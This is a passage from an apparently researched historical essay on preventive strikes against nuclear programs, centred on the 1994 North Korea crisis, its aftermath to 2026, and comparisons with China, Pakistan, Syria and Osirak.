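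According to the Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, Clinton decided the same day to send substantial reinforcements. Perry recalled that he was still briefing the president when the call came. Clinton may have accepted the recommendation in principle before he heard the offer, but the large deployment did not take place. The United States also stopped pressing for sanctions once North Korea confirmed the freeze.

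Critics thought Clinton had let North Korea off too lightly. One senator asked whether anyone in the administration "really is in charge" (Congressional Record, June 21, 1994). Richard Fisher of the conservative Heritage Foundation complained in *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* (1994) that Carter had declared the crisis over although the nuclear program was still a serious threat. Fisher was right that a freeze did not remove the threat, but a strike would also have left some of it in place and could have started a war.

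### Did Kim Young-sam prevent a war?

South Korea would have suffered most of the damage in that war. In April 1994 its defense minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out", according to a cable that the National Security Archive (2014) published. Perry assured him, "We will not initiate war." The cable is heavily redacted, so it isn't clear whether Perry mentioned that the Pentagon was preparing a strike.

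Kim Young-sam later claimed that he had stopped the attack. The Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 May, 2000* (2000) summarizes an interview he gave that month. Kim said he had learned that James Laney, the American ambassador, was about to announce the departure of embassy families, a step the United States usually took just before a war. He called Laney in and told him that he would not move "even a single soldier" if the United States bombed Yongbyon. Kim said he then argued with Clinton on the telephone for 32 minutes, and Clinton gave way.

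Kim's later versions differed. At a news conference he said that Clinton had told him of "an immediate bombardment" and that some of their calls had lasted more than 40 minutes, according to Fox News' *Clinton and former South Korean president argued over attacking North*. In 2000 he described one aircraft carrier off the coast, supported by other warships. At the news conference he described one carrier and seven cruisers and destroyers. By 2009 he was describing two carriers and 33 destroyers "waiting for an order", according to Na (2009) in *US Planned Attack on Yongbyon in 1994*.

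Gallucci and two other officials who had worked on the crisis, Joel Wit and Daniel Poneman, wrote a history of it, *Going Critical* (2004). Gallucci and other senior members of the administration dispute Kim's account. According to Hankyoreh, they say that Clinton and Kim did not speak by telephone at that time.

The two presidents did speak on June 3, but Kim was in Moscow at the time, and the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the President's Telephone Conversations* (1994) records that they agreed to seek UN sanctions. The argument Kim described would have taken place more than a week later, since he said that Jimmy Carter passed through Seoul about three days after it. The Clinton Presidential Library has released no transcript of such a call, but this is weak evidence against his account, because the released transcripts do not include the June 3 call either.

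The June 22 transcript is more damaging to Kim's story. The conversation was friendly, and he and Clinton discussed only the North Korean offer and a planned meeting between the two Korean leaders. If Kim had talked Clinton out of a war less than two weeks earlier, one of them would probably have mentioned it. Clinton did invite Kim to call him at "any time of day or night", which faintly resembles Kim's claim that Clinton had proposed a secret telephone line between their offices.

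Kim's own chief of staff, Park Kwan-yong, made Kim's account harder to believe. Park said he was astounded that the United States had planned an operation "without providing the slightest explanation or notification" to South Korea. He could have been describing the period before the call, but if Clinton personally told Kim that the bombers were about to attack, South Korea had been notified directly.

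The main problem with Kim's account is that Clinton does not seem to have been about to attack. When his advisers met on June 16, they discussed sanctions and reinforcements. Kim may well have protested strongly to Laney and later remembered a tense period as a single decisive quarrel. The Japan Times opinion piece *Thank Kim Young Sam for preserving the peace* (2015) accepted his version and said that the Americans had "decided to strike". In 2021 a South Korean presidential candidate also accepted it but blamed Kim for letting North Korea get the bomb.

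Kim was also less consistently cautious in 1994 than he later suggested. Han Sung-joo, his foreign minister, said that in 1993 the South Korean government had at times taken a harder line than the United States. Laney recalled that Han's mixture of pressure and incentives had "only hot and cold support" from Kim. On June 3, Kim agreed to pursue sanctions, which North Korea had said would mean war.

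South Korea still influenced the decision, even if Kim did not veto a strike. Its soldiers make up nine-tenths of the military casualties in Oberdorfer's figures, and Ashton Carter expected the fighting to take place in the crowded suburbs of Seoul. An American president could not have accepted a war there as a consequence of an American strike without damaging the alliance he was trying to defend.

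### Set aside, then overtaken

Perry has described what happened to the strike plan in slightly different ways. In 2003 he said he and his colleagues "did not ever reject it" but put it aside to try every alternative first. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times reported that he had "ultimately decided not to proceed" because he expected North Korea to retaliate against the South. Hankyoreh writes that Clinton canceled the imminent attack because of the likely damage, but the passages it quotes from Clinton's memoir show only that he was ready to risk war in March and received the casualty estimate in May.

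The accounts of the June meeting best fit Perry's earlier description. He had postponed the strike before June 16, mainly because he feared it might start a war, and Jimmy Carter's call then removed the immediate reason for a strike. No published account shows Clinton ordering the strike or formally rejecting it.

Without the call, the United States might have returned to the plan. Gallucci thought the country was heading toward military force, "not inevitably, but most likely". Sanctions could have provoked a North Korean attack, or North Korea could have started reprocessing while the Security Council debated. In the second case, Perry would have had to choose between the strike he had set aside and accepting a North Korea with half a dozen more bombs.

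### The Agreed Framework

Gallucci's talks with the North Koreans resumed in Geneva on July 8. Kim Il Sung died that day, and negotiators did not meet again until August. Clinton wanted to resume the talks quickly, partly because the spent fuel was becoming a safety problem in its pond. He told Kim Young-sam on July 14 that somebody would soon have to do something about it.

Kim Young-sam now worried that the Americans would concede too much. In August he warned Clinton that North Korea's promises "can't be relied on". On October 14 Clinton reminded him that they had agreed to seek terms that did not depend on trusting North Korea. Kim answered that the deal had caused the worst crisis of his presidency. It did not require North Korea to talk to the South, he said, and his own supporters suspected the Americans of making a secret bargain.

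The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on October 21, 1994. They arranged the main steps so that neither side had to meet all its commitments first.

| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Freezes the reactor, the reprocessing plant and construction of the larger reactors, with inspectors present | Supply heavy fuel oil every year to replace the lost energy |
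| During construction | Stores the spent fuel in sealed canisters and does not reprocess it | Build two light-water reactors with a total output of 2,000 megawatts |
| Before the light-water reactors are complete | Accounts fully for its past plutonium, including at the two suspected waste sites | Deliver the main nuclear components only after this |
| At the end | Dismantles the frozen plants and lets the spent fuel leave the country | Complete the second reactor |

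North Korea also agreed to remain in the Nonproliferation Treaty. The United States and North Korea promised to ease trade restrictions and open liaison offices in each other's capitals, as steps toward normal relations. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors, and South Korea's share was about $3 billion. The United States paid for most of the oil, and Perry took the first year's $10 million or $15 million from Pentagon emergency funds. The agreement was not a treaty, so Clinton did not need the Senate's approval, which angered many senators.

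Chung Chung-wook, Kim Young-sam's former national security adviser, later wondered whether coal or hydroelectric plants would have been a better offer than light-water reactors. The reactors would take ten years or more to produce electricity, and North Korea could keep its frozen nuclear facilities for most of that time. With a coal or hydroelectric plant, North Korea would have had to start dismantling them sooner.

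The Agreed Framework did not limit North Korea's missiles. It also gave inspectors no regular way to search for a hidden weapons laboratory or enrichment plant outside Yongbyon, because the American negotiators had judged that North Korea would never accept such searches. When members of Congress asked Gallucci in 1995 whether North Korea could cheat, he said that it could, probably with centrifuges. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of using centrifuges to cheat.

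## North Korea after 1994: a freeze, a collapse and an arsenal

North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon during the eight years the Agreed Framework lasted. In December 2001 Thomas Hubbard, the American ambassador in Seoul, told Minnich that the agreement was "designed to freeze North Korea's existing nuclear program, and it has done that" (*The Denuclearization of North Korea*, 2002). Hubbard was right about the existing program, but by then North Korea was probably working on a second one.

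### The plutonium North Korea did not make

North Korea shut down its small reactor and stopped building the two larger ones, at Yongbyon and nearby Taechon. The small reactor could have made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to figures in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework*. Over eight years it would have made about 48 kilograms, enough for six bombs by the IAEA's measure, or nine at the 5 kilograms per bomb that the center assumed. The spent fuel from 1994 held another 25 to 30 kilograms, which North Korea left in storage under inspection.

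The unfinished reactors would have made far more plutonium, together about 275 kilograms a year once complete, according to the CIA's unclassified estimate of November 2002, *Nuclear Weapons*. Estimates of what the freeze prevented therefore depend mainly on how soon North Korea would have finished them. The Nautilus Institute's 2000 essay *Clinton and North Korea* suggested that the arsenal might have been growing by 10 to 12 weapons a year by the end of the century. William Perry, who reviewed American policy toward North Korea for President Clinton in 1998 and 1999, told reporters that Yongbyon could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs in five years, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Perry Albright Press Briefing*. Hubbard gave the highest figure, concluding in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by then, according to the Arms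 Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

A hundred weapons would have taken less than two years of full production, so Hubbard's figure is theoretically possible. But North Korea's economy was collapsing and the country suffered a famine in the mid-1990s, so it might have finished the large reactors years late or not at all. The six to nine bombs from the small reactor are a much safer estimate.

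North Korea never completed either of the larger reactors. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw the one at Yongbyon in January 2004 and found it badly deteriorated. When the freeze ended, North Korea could restart only the small reactor.

### Who broke the agreement

Relations improved for a while. In September 1999 North Korea agreed to stop testing long-range missiles while talks continued, and Clinton announced that he would lift some sanctions. The National Security Archive considers Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's visit to Pyongyang in October 2000 the high point. President George W. Bush took office three months later and was much more suspicious of the agreement.

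The American government blamed North Korea for the collapse. *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003) reports that American intelligence agencies identified a secret enrichment program in the summer of 2002. A. Q. Khan had supplied some of the centrifuges. In October James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence in Pyongyang. According to the American account, summarized by the Congressional Research Service (2003), the North Koreans admitted having the program. They later denied both the program and the admission.

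North Korea blamed the United States, and it had real grievances. The United States and its partners had meant to finish the light-water reactors by 2003, but in June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that they would not be finished until "well beyond 2010". According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Freezes Missile Tests*, when Clinton announced the sanctions relief in 1999, North Korea's news agency complained that it had come "belatedly" and was not "comprehensive". In January 2002 Bush named North Korea part of an "axis of evil", along with Iraq, which he was soon preparing to invade.

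Some Americans also doubted the evidence. The journalist Selig Harrison argued in *Did North Korea Cheat?* (2005) that the Bush administration had relied on sketchy data and exaggerated it, much as it had with Iraq. In his view, officials had blurred the difference between enriching uranium for a power reactor and enriching it for a bomb. But he conceded that North Korea would technically have violated the 1994 agreement by enriching uranium at all, even to low levels, or by building a plant to do so.

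Harrison's case was stronger on the urgency of the threat. Pollack wrote that the enrichment plant was at least three years from operating. In December 2002 the CIA thought the plant could yield two or more bombs a year after 2004. By 2007 American intelligence officials were less confident that North Korea was still working toward production on that scale. North Korea showed foreigners a working plant in 2010, which makes it hard to believe that the agencies had imagined the whole program but does not establish how far the work had progressed by 2002.

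The American response put at risk the plutonium freeze, the part of the agreement that was still working. On November 14, 2002, the United States and its partners decided to stop the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals and cameras at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Nonproliferation Treaty in January 2003 and soon restarted the reactor. The United States had confronted North Korea over enriched uranium that was still years away, and now risked losing the controls on plutonium that North Korea could extract within months.

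### The fuel leaves the pond, 2003

Bush did not attack North Korea in early 2003, when the situation was again close to the one Perry had faced in June 1994. The spent fuel was at Yongbyon, and North Korea was preparing to reprocess it. This time, the inspectors had gone and the United States was about to invade Iraq.

North Korea said it had finished reprocessing all the fuel by the end of June. When Hecker visited in January 2004, his hosts showed him that the storage pond where inspectors had left the fuel was empty, and let him hold a jar that they said contained plutonium metal. He could not confirm on the spot that they had reprocessed every rod.

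Until 2003, bombing Yongbyon could have buried the plutonium for about five weapons. Afterward that plutonium could have been anywhere in the country, and an attack on the reactor could only have limited how many more bombs North Korea made. For anyone planning a strike, this change mattered more than the first nuclear test three years later.

### A missile on its launch pad, 2006

In June 2006 North Korean technicians were reportedly fueling a Taepodong-2, a missile that some experts thought could reach the United States. Perry and Ashton Carter, who had planned the attack on Yongbyon in 1994, urged Bush to warn North Korea that the United States would destroy the missile unless the fuel was drained (Carter and Perry 2006, *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*). They wrote that a submarine could hit the launch pad with a conventionally armed cruise missile. The Taepodong-2 would probably explode,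 because it was several stories high, thin-skinned and full of fuel.

Carter and Perry wanted to prevent the test because North Korean engineers could use the flight data to build "a whole arsenal of missiles" and hide them in tunnels. Shooting the missile down in flight would come too late to deny the engineers much of that data, and American interceptors had a poor record. Carter and Perry discussed their idea alongside Bush's doctrine of "preemption", but by Gray's definition the strike would have been preventive, since North Korea was preparing a test and not an attack.

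Charles Pritchard, a former American envoy for talks with North Korea, objected in a *Washington Post* article that Dawn reprinted. Carter and Perry had recommended sending air and naval forces to the region in case North Korea retaliated. Pritchard asked whether Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and successor, would see that buildup and believe that the Americans wanted to destroy only one missile. He also feared that North Korea might take revenge later by giving plutonium to Al Qaeda. And he disputed Carter and Perry's justification that North Korea had "pledged not to launch" the Taepodong missile, because North Korea had announced in March 2005 that it no longer considered itself bound by the pledge.

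Perry had expected North Korea to retaliate in 1994, but the two men now thought it unlikely to act on a threat of war. One reason was that invading the South would bring down the North Korean government, but that had been just as true in 1994. The new reasons were that the target was so small and that South Korea would take no part. They expected South Korea to oppose the strike "vigorously" and hoped this would give the North less reason to attack the South.

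That argument turned an ally's objections into an advantage, but it depended on North Korea making that distinction while under attack. A mistake would also have been more dangerous than in 1994 because, by Carter and Perry's own count, North Korea had obtained enough plutonium for six to eight bombs since 2003.

The Bush administration did not take up the idea. It only hinted that it might shoot the missile down if it came near American territory, according to Brookings' *Preemption and North Korea*. Dick Cheney, now vice president, said that anyone who struck another country had better be prepared to fire more than one shot. North Korea launched the missile on July 4, and it failed within a minute. Carter and Perry then argued in *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles* for destroying the next missile at its test site.

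On October 9, 2006, North Korea tested a nuclear device. The explosion was weak, probably less than a kiloton, but after it nobody could treat the country's plutonium as only a potential weapon. North Korea had removed the spent fuel from its storage pond three years earlier.

### The centrifuge hall

North Korea agreed to shut the reactor again in 2007, during six-country talks that included China, Russia and Japan. It blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras the next year. But the talks failed over how to verify its declarations, and in April 2009 it expelled the inspectors for the last time. It carried out its second nuclear test in May.

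In November 2010 North Korean officials took Hecker and two colleagues to a building at Yongbyon that had once made reactor fuel. The visitors saw long rows of centrifuges through a window above the main hall. Their guides said there were 2,000, already producing low-enriched uranium for a new power reactor. Hecker calculated that the same machines, rearranged, could make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, more than one significant quantity.

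The hall had not been there when foreigners were last in the building, in early 2009. Hecker doubted that anyone could install and run 2,000 centrifuges so quickly without practicing elsewhere first. He suspected that North Korea had at least one more enrichment site, and in 2018 American researchers publicly identified a likely one at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. It had no known reactor or pond to draw attention to it. An attack that destroyed everything at Yongbyon in 2010 would probably have missed both Kangson and North Korea's bombs.

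### The limited-strike debate of 2017–18

North Korea tested two intercontinental missiles in July 2017 and a larger one in November that could probably reach any part of the United States. On September 3 it carried out its sixth nuclear test, of what it called a hydrogen bomb. Most estimates put the explosion above 100 kilotons, far more than in any of its earlier tests.

H. R. McMaster, President Donald Trump's national security adviser, said in August 2017 that the government had to prepare every option, including a military one, to stop North Korea from threatening the United States with nuclear weapons. That winter the press reported that officials were considering a "bloody nose" strike, a single attack on a missile site or nuclear plant meant to frighten Kim Jong Un without provoking him into war. Administration officials told senators in February 2018 that they had no such strategy.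 No published document contains a plan, so it is unclear how seriously anyone in the White House took the idea.

Some people outside the administration argued openly for force. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, made a legal case for striking first in the *Wall Street Journal* in February. Senator Lindsey Graham had said the previous summer that if thousands died in a war to stop Kim, they would "die over there" and not in America. Perry had worried in 1994 about retaliation against an ally, but Graham treated it as a reason for an American president to act sooner, before North Korean missiles could reach American cities.

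President Moon Jae-in of South Korea replied in August 2017 that only his country could decide on military action on the Korean Peninsula. The best-known American objection came from Victor Cha, whom the White House had considered for ambassador to Seoul and then dropped. He pointed out that supporters of a limited strike contradicted themselves by saying Kim was too reckless to deter while counting on him to be deterred from hitting back. Cha also thought a strike would only delay the program, because much of it was in places the United States did not know about or could not reach.

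The Pentagon agreed with Cha about North Korea's nuclear weapons sites. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont wrote in a letter to two members of Congress that only a ground invasion could find and destroy all of them with complete certainty. The Congressional Research Service estimated that between 30,000 and 300,000 people could die in the first days of a war even if North Korea used only conventional weapons.

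| | 1994 | 2006 | 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the proposed strike | Yongbyon complex | One missile on its launch pad | A missile or nuclear site, never named |
| Where the fissile material was | Mostly in a known storage pond | Separated and hidden | Hidden, with production at Yongbyon and at least one other site |
| North Korea's weapons | Perhaps one or two, untested | Plutonium for six to eight more bombs | Roughly 10 to 60, after six tests |
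| Farthest likely reach of nuclear retaliation | Doubtful beyond Korea | Possibly Japan | Possibly the continental United States |

The strikes proposed against North Korea became smaller as the country grew stronger. The 1994 plan would have seriously damaged the nuclear program. In 2006 Carter and Perry hoped to block one line of development, and by 2017 supporters of a limited strike wanted mainly to change Kim's mind. An attacker trying to change an opponent's mind depends on that opponent's restraint even more than one who can destroy its weapons.

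An attacker in 2017 also could have known little about the size of North Korea's arsenal. SIPRI estimated 10 to 20 warheads at the start of that year, and a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency estimate that summer allowed for as many as 60.

Kim sent a delegation to the Winter Olympics in South Korea in February 2018, and in March Trump accepted his invitation to meet. In Singapore in June, they signed a statement promising "complete denuclearization" of the peninsula, with little detail on how to achieve it. American intelligence agencies continued to warn that North Korea had not stopped its work, as Wampler notes. In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon, the complex the United States had nearly gone to war over in 1994, in return for relief from the most damaging sanctions. Trump refused, partly because the offer left out another enrichment site.

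### Sixty warheads

North Korea left the Yongbyon reactor idle from December 2018 until about July 2021, according to Janes' *North Korea appears to have restarted nuclear reactor at Yongbyon, says IAEA*. Its arsenal has since grown quickly. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had about 60 assembled warheads and enough fissile material for at least 90. The warhead estimate has risen by 10 in a year and doubled since 2023 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). In April, Rafael Grossi of the IAEA spoke of "a few dozen warheads" and a "very serious increase" in North Korea's ability to make more (Euronews, 2026).

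Uranium probably accounts for most of the growth. In June Kim visited a new two-story enrichment plant, and state media published photographs of it. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026) reported that IAEA analysts compared the photographs with satellite images and concluded that the plant was a second one at Yongbyon, with room for up to 28 cascades. The analysts also found that an annex at Kangson had started operating. A third enrichment site is probably at Kusong, and by late October North Korea had finished the outside of another extension at Yongbyon, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reported.

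VERTIC, a London research group that studies treaty verification, estimates that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson can now make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That would be enough for 15 bombs by the IAEA's measure, and it does not include Kusong. The figure is an estimate of capacity, not actual production. Outsiders have to guess how well the centrifuges work and how many are running, and no inspector has been in the country since 2009. Kim said in June that production capacity for weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years, according to *Kim Jong Un Vows Exponential Nuclear Arsenal Expansion* (2026).

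The United States, Japan and South Korea still officially seek "complete denuclearization", and repeated that goal in March in the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *Trilateral Statement* (2026). Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister, has called North Korea's nuclear status "absolute" and those who hope to reverse it "idiots". Trump's public tone has been friendlier than his government's policy. In August he ordered cuts to military exercises with South Korea and called the North "unthreatening and respectful", according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 19, 2026* (2026).

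In November Trump went to China for a summit and spoke of meeting Kim again, but came home without seeing him. Edward Howell, who has written a book on North Korea's alliances, said Kim would talk only if the United States accepted North Korea as a nuclear state (Cole, *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening*, 2026). Days later Kim toured his nuclear plants and called for more weapons (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026). He described the threat from "enemy states" as current and long-term (Xinhua, *Top DPRK leader inspects nuclear materials production sites*, 2026).

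On December 3, Zwirko (2026) reported in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* that satellite images showed work had begun on a large new building. The site is next to the reactor that Perry and Ashton Carter had planned to bomb in 1994.

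## Why the strikes were declined, and whether they would have worked

Seven reasons for not striking recur in the records of these debates, though no decision rested on all of them. In the table, "strong" means documents or credible accounts show that officials gave the reason real weight, and "no record" means no such source shows anyone considering it.

| Reason | United States on China, 1963–64 | United States on Pakistan, 1979 | India on Pakistan, 1981–84 | Israel on Pakistan, 1980s | United States on North Korea, 1994 |
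|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown sites | Some | No record | No record | No record | Some |
| Short delay | Strong | No record | No record | No record | Little |
| Retaliation | Some | No record | Strong | No record | Strong |
| Refusal by an ally or rival power | Strong (Soviet Union) | No record | Some (United States) | Reported (India) | Disputed (South Korea) |
| Political cost | Strong | Some | Some | No record | Some |
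| Diplomatic alternative | Little | Strong | Little | No record | Strong |
| Belief that the bomb could be lived with | Strong, but disputed | Little | Possible | None | None |
| **Probable decisive reason** | Political cost, for a bomb that seemed tolerable | Unclear | Retaliation against Trombay | India's refusal | Retaliation against South Korea, then Kim Il Sung's offer |
| **Confidence** | Fairly high | Low | Fairly high | Low | High |

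In 1963 the United States lacked the Soviet consent that General LeMay had considered so important. By September 1964 President Johnson's advisers objected mainly to the political damage an unprovoked attack would do, as shown by their willingness to consider bombing the plants if the United States were already fighting China. War would not have made the plants easier to find or the delay to China's program longer, but the attack would no longer have been unprovoked. War would also have made retaliation against Taiwan less of an added danger, so political damage was probably not the advisers' only concern. The prospect of that damage was enough to stop them because many officials had come to agree with Robert Johnson that a Chinese bomb would change little.

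The best-documented reason India declined to strike is that it feared an attack on Trombay. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also quotes an Indian fear that "the international community would condemn us". That may well have mattered, but the evidence for it is thinner. Israel needed an Indian base to reach Kahuta, so if the accounts of Israel's offer are right, India's refusal was enough to end the idea.

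The record is clearest for North Korea. William Perry thought a North Korean bomb intolerable and expected a strike to succeed, but he held back because of the North's likely response. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* quotes General Gary Luck's warning that if the Americans copied the Osirak raid in North Korea, "they will be coming south". Jimmy Carter's telephone call then gave Clinton a reason not to return to the plan. South Korea's objections are harder to weigh, partly because its position shifted. According to Fuhrmann, it had seriously considered its own raid on Yongbyon as early as 1991.

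The American decision on Kahuta is the most obscure, since it isn't clear that anyone formally proposed an attack. Officials wanted Pakistan's cooperation in a region where they had just lost Iran as an ally, and they still hoped that export controls and aid might stop the program. Either reason could explain why they dropped covert action so quickly.

Doubts about whether a strike would work do not seem to have decided any of these cases. In 1964 Robert Johnson stressed that a strike would delay China's program only briefly, but American agencies thought in 1981 that an Indian raid would set Pakistan's program back several years, and the officials who planned a strike on North Korea in 1994 were even more confident. The worst intelligence failure, the misreading of Lanzhou, did not influence the decision on China because nobody in Washington knew about it. Where the record is clear, governments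 held back mainly because of what might happen to them or their allies after a successful raid.

### When states consider attacking

The best-known statistical study of the subject seems to contradict this. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Consideration counted as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized force, argued for it in private, or asked another government for help.

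States were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, when they had fought that state before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Neither possible retaliation nor fear of international condemnation appeared to deter attackers.

In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran part of Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis using the original data and code. They got the same coefficient for past violent conflict, 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. The rerun checked the arithmetic but not whether the original data set included the right cases.

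That choice matters when the cases are few and some are unclear. For example, Fuhrmann, citing a history by Bharat Karnad, writes that Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Kahuta that fell through at the "last minute". The evidence for her approval is weak. The Kahuta plans would probably still count without her approval, because her advisers recommended an attack. Other secret debates may be missing from the data.

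The debates over China, Pakistan and North Korea mostly fit the theory. American troops had fought both Chinese and North Korean forces in the Korean War, India and Pakistan had fought three wars, and dictators ruled all three target states. The United States had never fought Pakistan and had a security agreement with it, so under the theory we would expect little American interest in bombing Kahuta. Israel's reported interest fits less well, because Israel and Pakistan had not fought a war against each other.

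The theory explains why governments considered attacking, not why they decided against it. Fuhrmann writes that the United States spared the Chinese and North Korean plants partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe, but he concedes in a note that many such factors were statistically insignificant. These statements can both be true because a plan dropped for fear of retaliation still counts as serious consideration in the data, alongside attacks that went ahead. Fear of retaliation would show up clearly as a deterrent only if it kept governments from considering an attack at all.

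Studying only completed attacks would avoid this problem, but too few took place outside wartime. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted two peacetime attacks since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

The Syrian case allows a more direct comparison because two governments considered the same target at the same time. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush recalled in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the Air Force could destroy it, "no sweat", but that attacking a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself, and few leaders condemned it. Israel had fought several wars with Syria and lay within easy reach of a Syrian bomb, so it accepted political consequences that the United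 States, which faced much less danger, would not. This supports the claim that a sense of threat can outweigh the downsides of an attack, but it also shows that concern about political consequences can stop an attack that a government knows would be militarily easy.

Sobek, Foster and Robison studied conflict in general rather than raids on nuclear plants. They argue that a nuclear program gives other states a reason to settle their grievances by force before the program is complete, and their cross-national data support this. American officials faced that incentive in 1964 and again in 1994, but other considerations outweighed it.

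### What leaders believed

Rachel Whitlark, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, gives more weight to individual leaders. In her 2017 article "Nuclear Beliefs", she argues that they take office with settled views about the spread of nuclear weapons. Some expect new nuclear states to be cautious because nuclear war would be so destructive. Others expect accidents, aggression and further proliferation. In her theory, a leader will not consider force if he is optimistic about new nuclear states in general and believes the one in question can be deterred. Any other leader will at least ask for military options. In her 2021 book, she compares Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson, Clinton, both Bushes and several Israeli prime ministers, and treats a leader's beliefs as "the driving force" behind policy, according to Georgia Tech.

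China is a good test of how much the president mattered, because the president changed while the target and most of the advisers stayed the same. Kennedy had long worried that each new arsenal would encourage others, and he doubted that anyone could deter Mao. Lyndon Johnson, whom Whitlark calls a "weak optimist" with "rather unsophisticated views of international affairs", did not feel threatened enough to accept the consequences of an attack.

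Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, finds the argument compelling but sees several problems with its account of Johnson. Kennedy had already ordered studies of an attack, so Johnson did not need to ask for them. Johnson may also have reviewed the options and decided that it was too late. After the Chinese test, he appointed the Gilpatric committee, which discussed force, and he later championed the Nonproliferation Treaty, which is hard to reconcile with describing him as an optimist.

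On September 15, 1964, Johnson approved an approach to the Soviet ambassador that could have led to joint "preventive military action". That decision also makes it hard to say he never considered an attack, though he plainly wanted one less than Kennedy had.

Whitlark's other classifications have similar problems. She lists the elder Bush as never having considered force against North Korea, but Volpe points out that several of Bush's senior officials, including Dick Cheney, were deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons. They ruled out force to protect the diplomacy. She also lists the younger Bush as never having considered force against Syria, although he writes in his memoir that he considered a raid and rejected it. She may be right by her own definition, which requires a leader to ask for feasibility studies, but that definition leaves out a president who already knows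 that a raid is feasible.

Optimism about proliferation is also too rare among leaders to explain why nearly all of them refrain from attacking. According to Volpe, almost all American officials after the Cold War regarded proliferation as dangerous, and many during the Cold War thought the danger depended on the country.

Leaders' beliefs seem to matter most at the start, when they decide whether to ask for a plan. Whitlark distinguishes this decision from the decision to use force, and her article concentrates on the first. In 1994 Perry was as pessimistic as Kennedy had been and ordered a plan, but North Korea's artillery gave him a strong reason not to use it. In 1964 the likely retaliation was milder, so the decision to strike depended more on how dangerous the president thought a Chinese bomb would be.

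### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show how delay, retaliation and beliefs about the bomb fit together. It is only an illustration, because it combines a delay estimated for China with casualties estimated for Korea and uses invented probabilities.

Suppose that an attacker has a 50 percent chance of hitting every key site. Full success buys 4.5 years, the middle of Robert Johnson's estimate, and a partial success buys one year. The expected delay is

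0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.75 years.

Suppose also that the strike has a 10 percent chance of starting a war with 542,000 military casualties, the total that American commanders reportedly gave Clinton. The expected number of casualties is

0.1 × 542,000 = 54,200,

or almost 20,000 for each year of delay.

Better intelligence would improve this result only moderately. With a 90 percent chance of hitting every site, the expected delay rises to 4.15 years and expected casualties per year of delay fall to about 13,000. Reducing the risk of war from 10 percent to 1 percent has a much larger effect, lowering that figure to about 2,000. This helps explain why Perry did not want to send his aircraft even though he was certain they would destroy Yongbyon.

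Whether 20,000 casualties are too many for a year of delay depends on how dangerous the bomb is, so leaders who judge that danger differently could agree on every military estimate and still reach opposite decisions. If a nuclear war would cause a million casualties, the strike prevents as many expected casualties as it causes only if the bomb adds about 2 percentage points to the risk of such a war each year. Robert Johnson would probably have thought that figure far too high for China in the 1960s, but Kennedy might not have.

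A single strike also buys only a few years. If an attacker wanted to hold a program down for fifty years and gained 4.5 years each time, it would need

50 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 11.1,

or about a dozen strikes, all completely successful. At even odds each time, the chance of twelve complete successes in a row is 1 in 4,096. If every strike carried a separate 10 percent risk of war, the chance of at least one war would be

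1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72 percent.

These figures are too favorable to the attacker because they assume that the target never gets better at hiding its plants. They may also overstate the attacker's difficulties, since a government that did not retaliate the first time might be less likely to do so later, and the attacker would not need fifty years if that government fell or changed its mind.

The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraq's nuclear program, writes that an attacker's only options after a strike are "more strikes, containment or regime change". All three were tried on Iraq between 1991 and 2003. She judges that the air strikes were largely ineffectual, containment broke down and regime change was disastrous.

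### The dispute over Osirak

Supporters of preventive strikes usually cite Osirak as their best example. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney thanked the pilots for making the 1991 Gulf War easier. The analyst Kenneth Pollack argued that even a temporary delay was enough, because it kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 and because postwar inspections then kept it from ever getting one.

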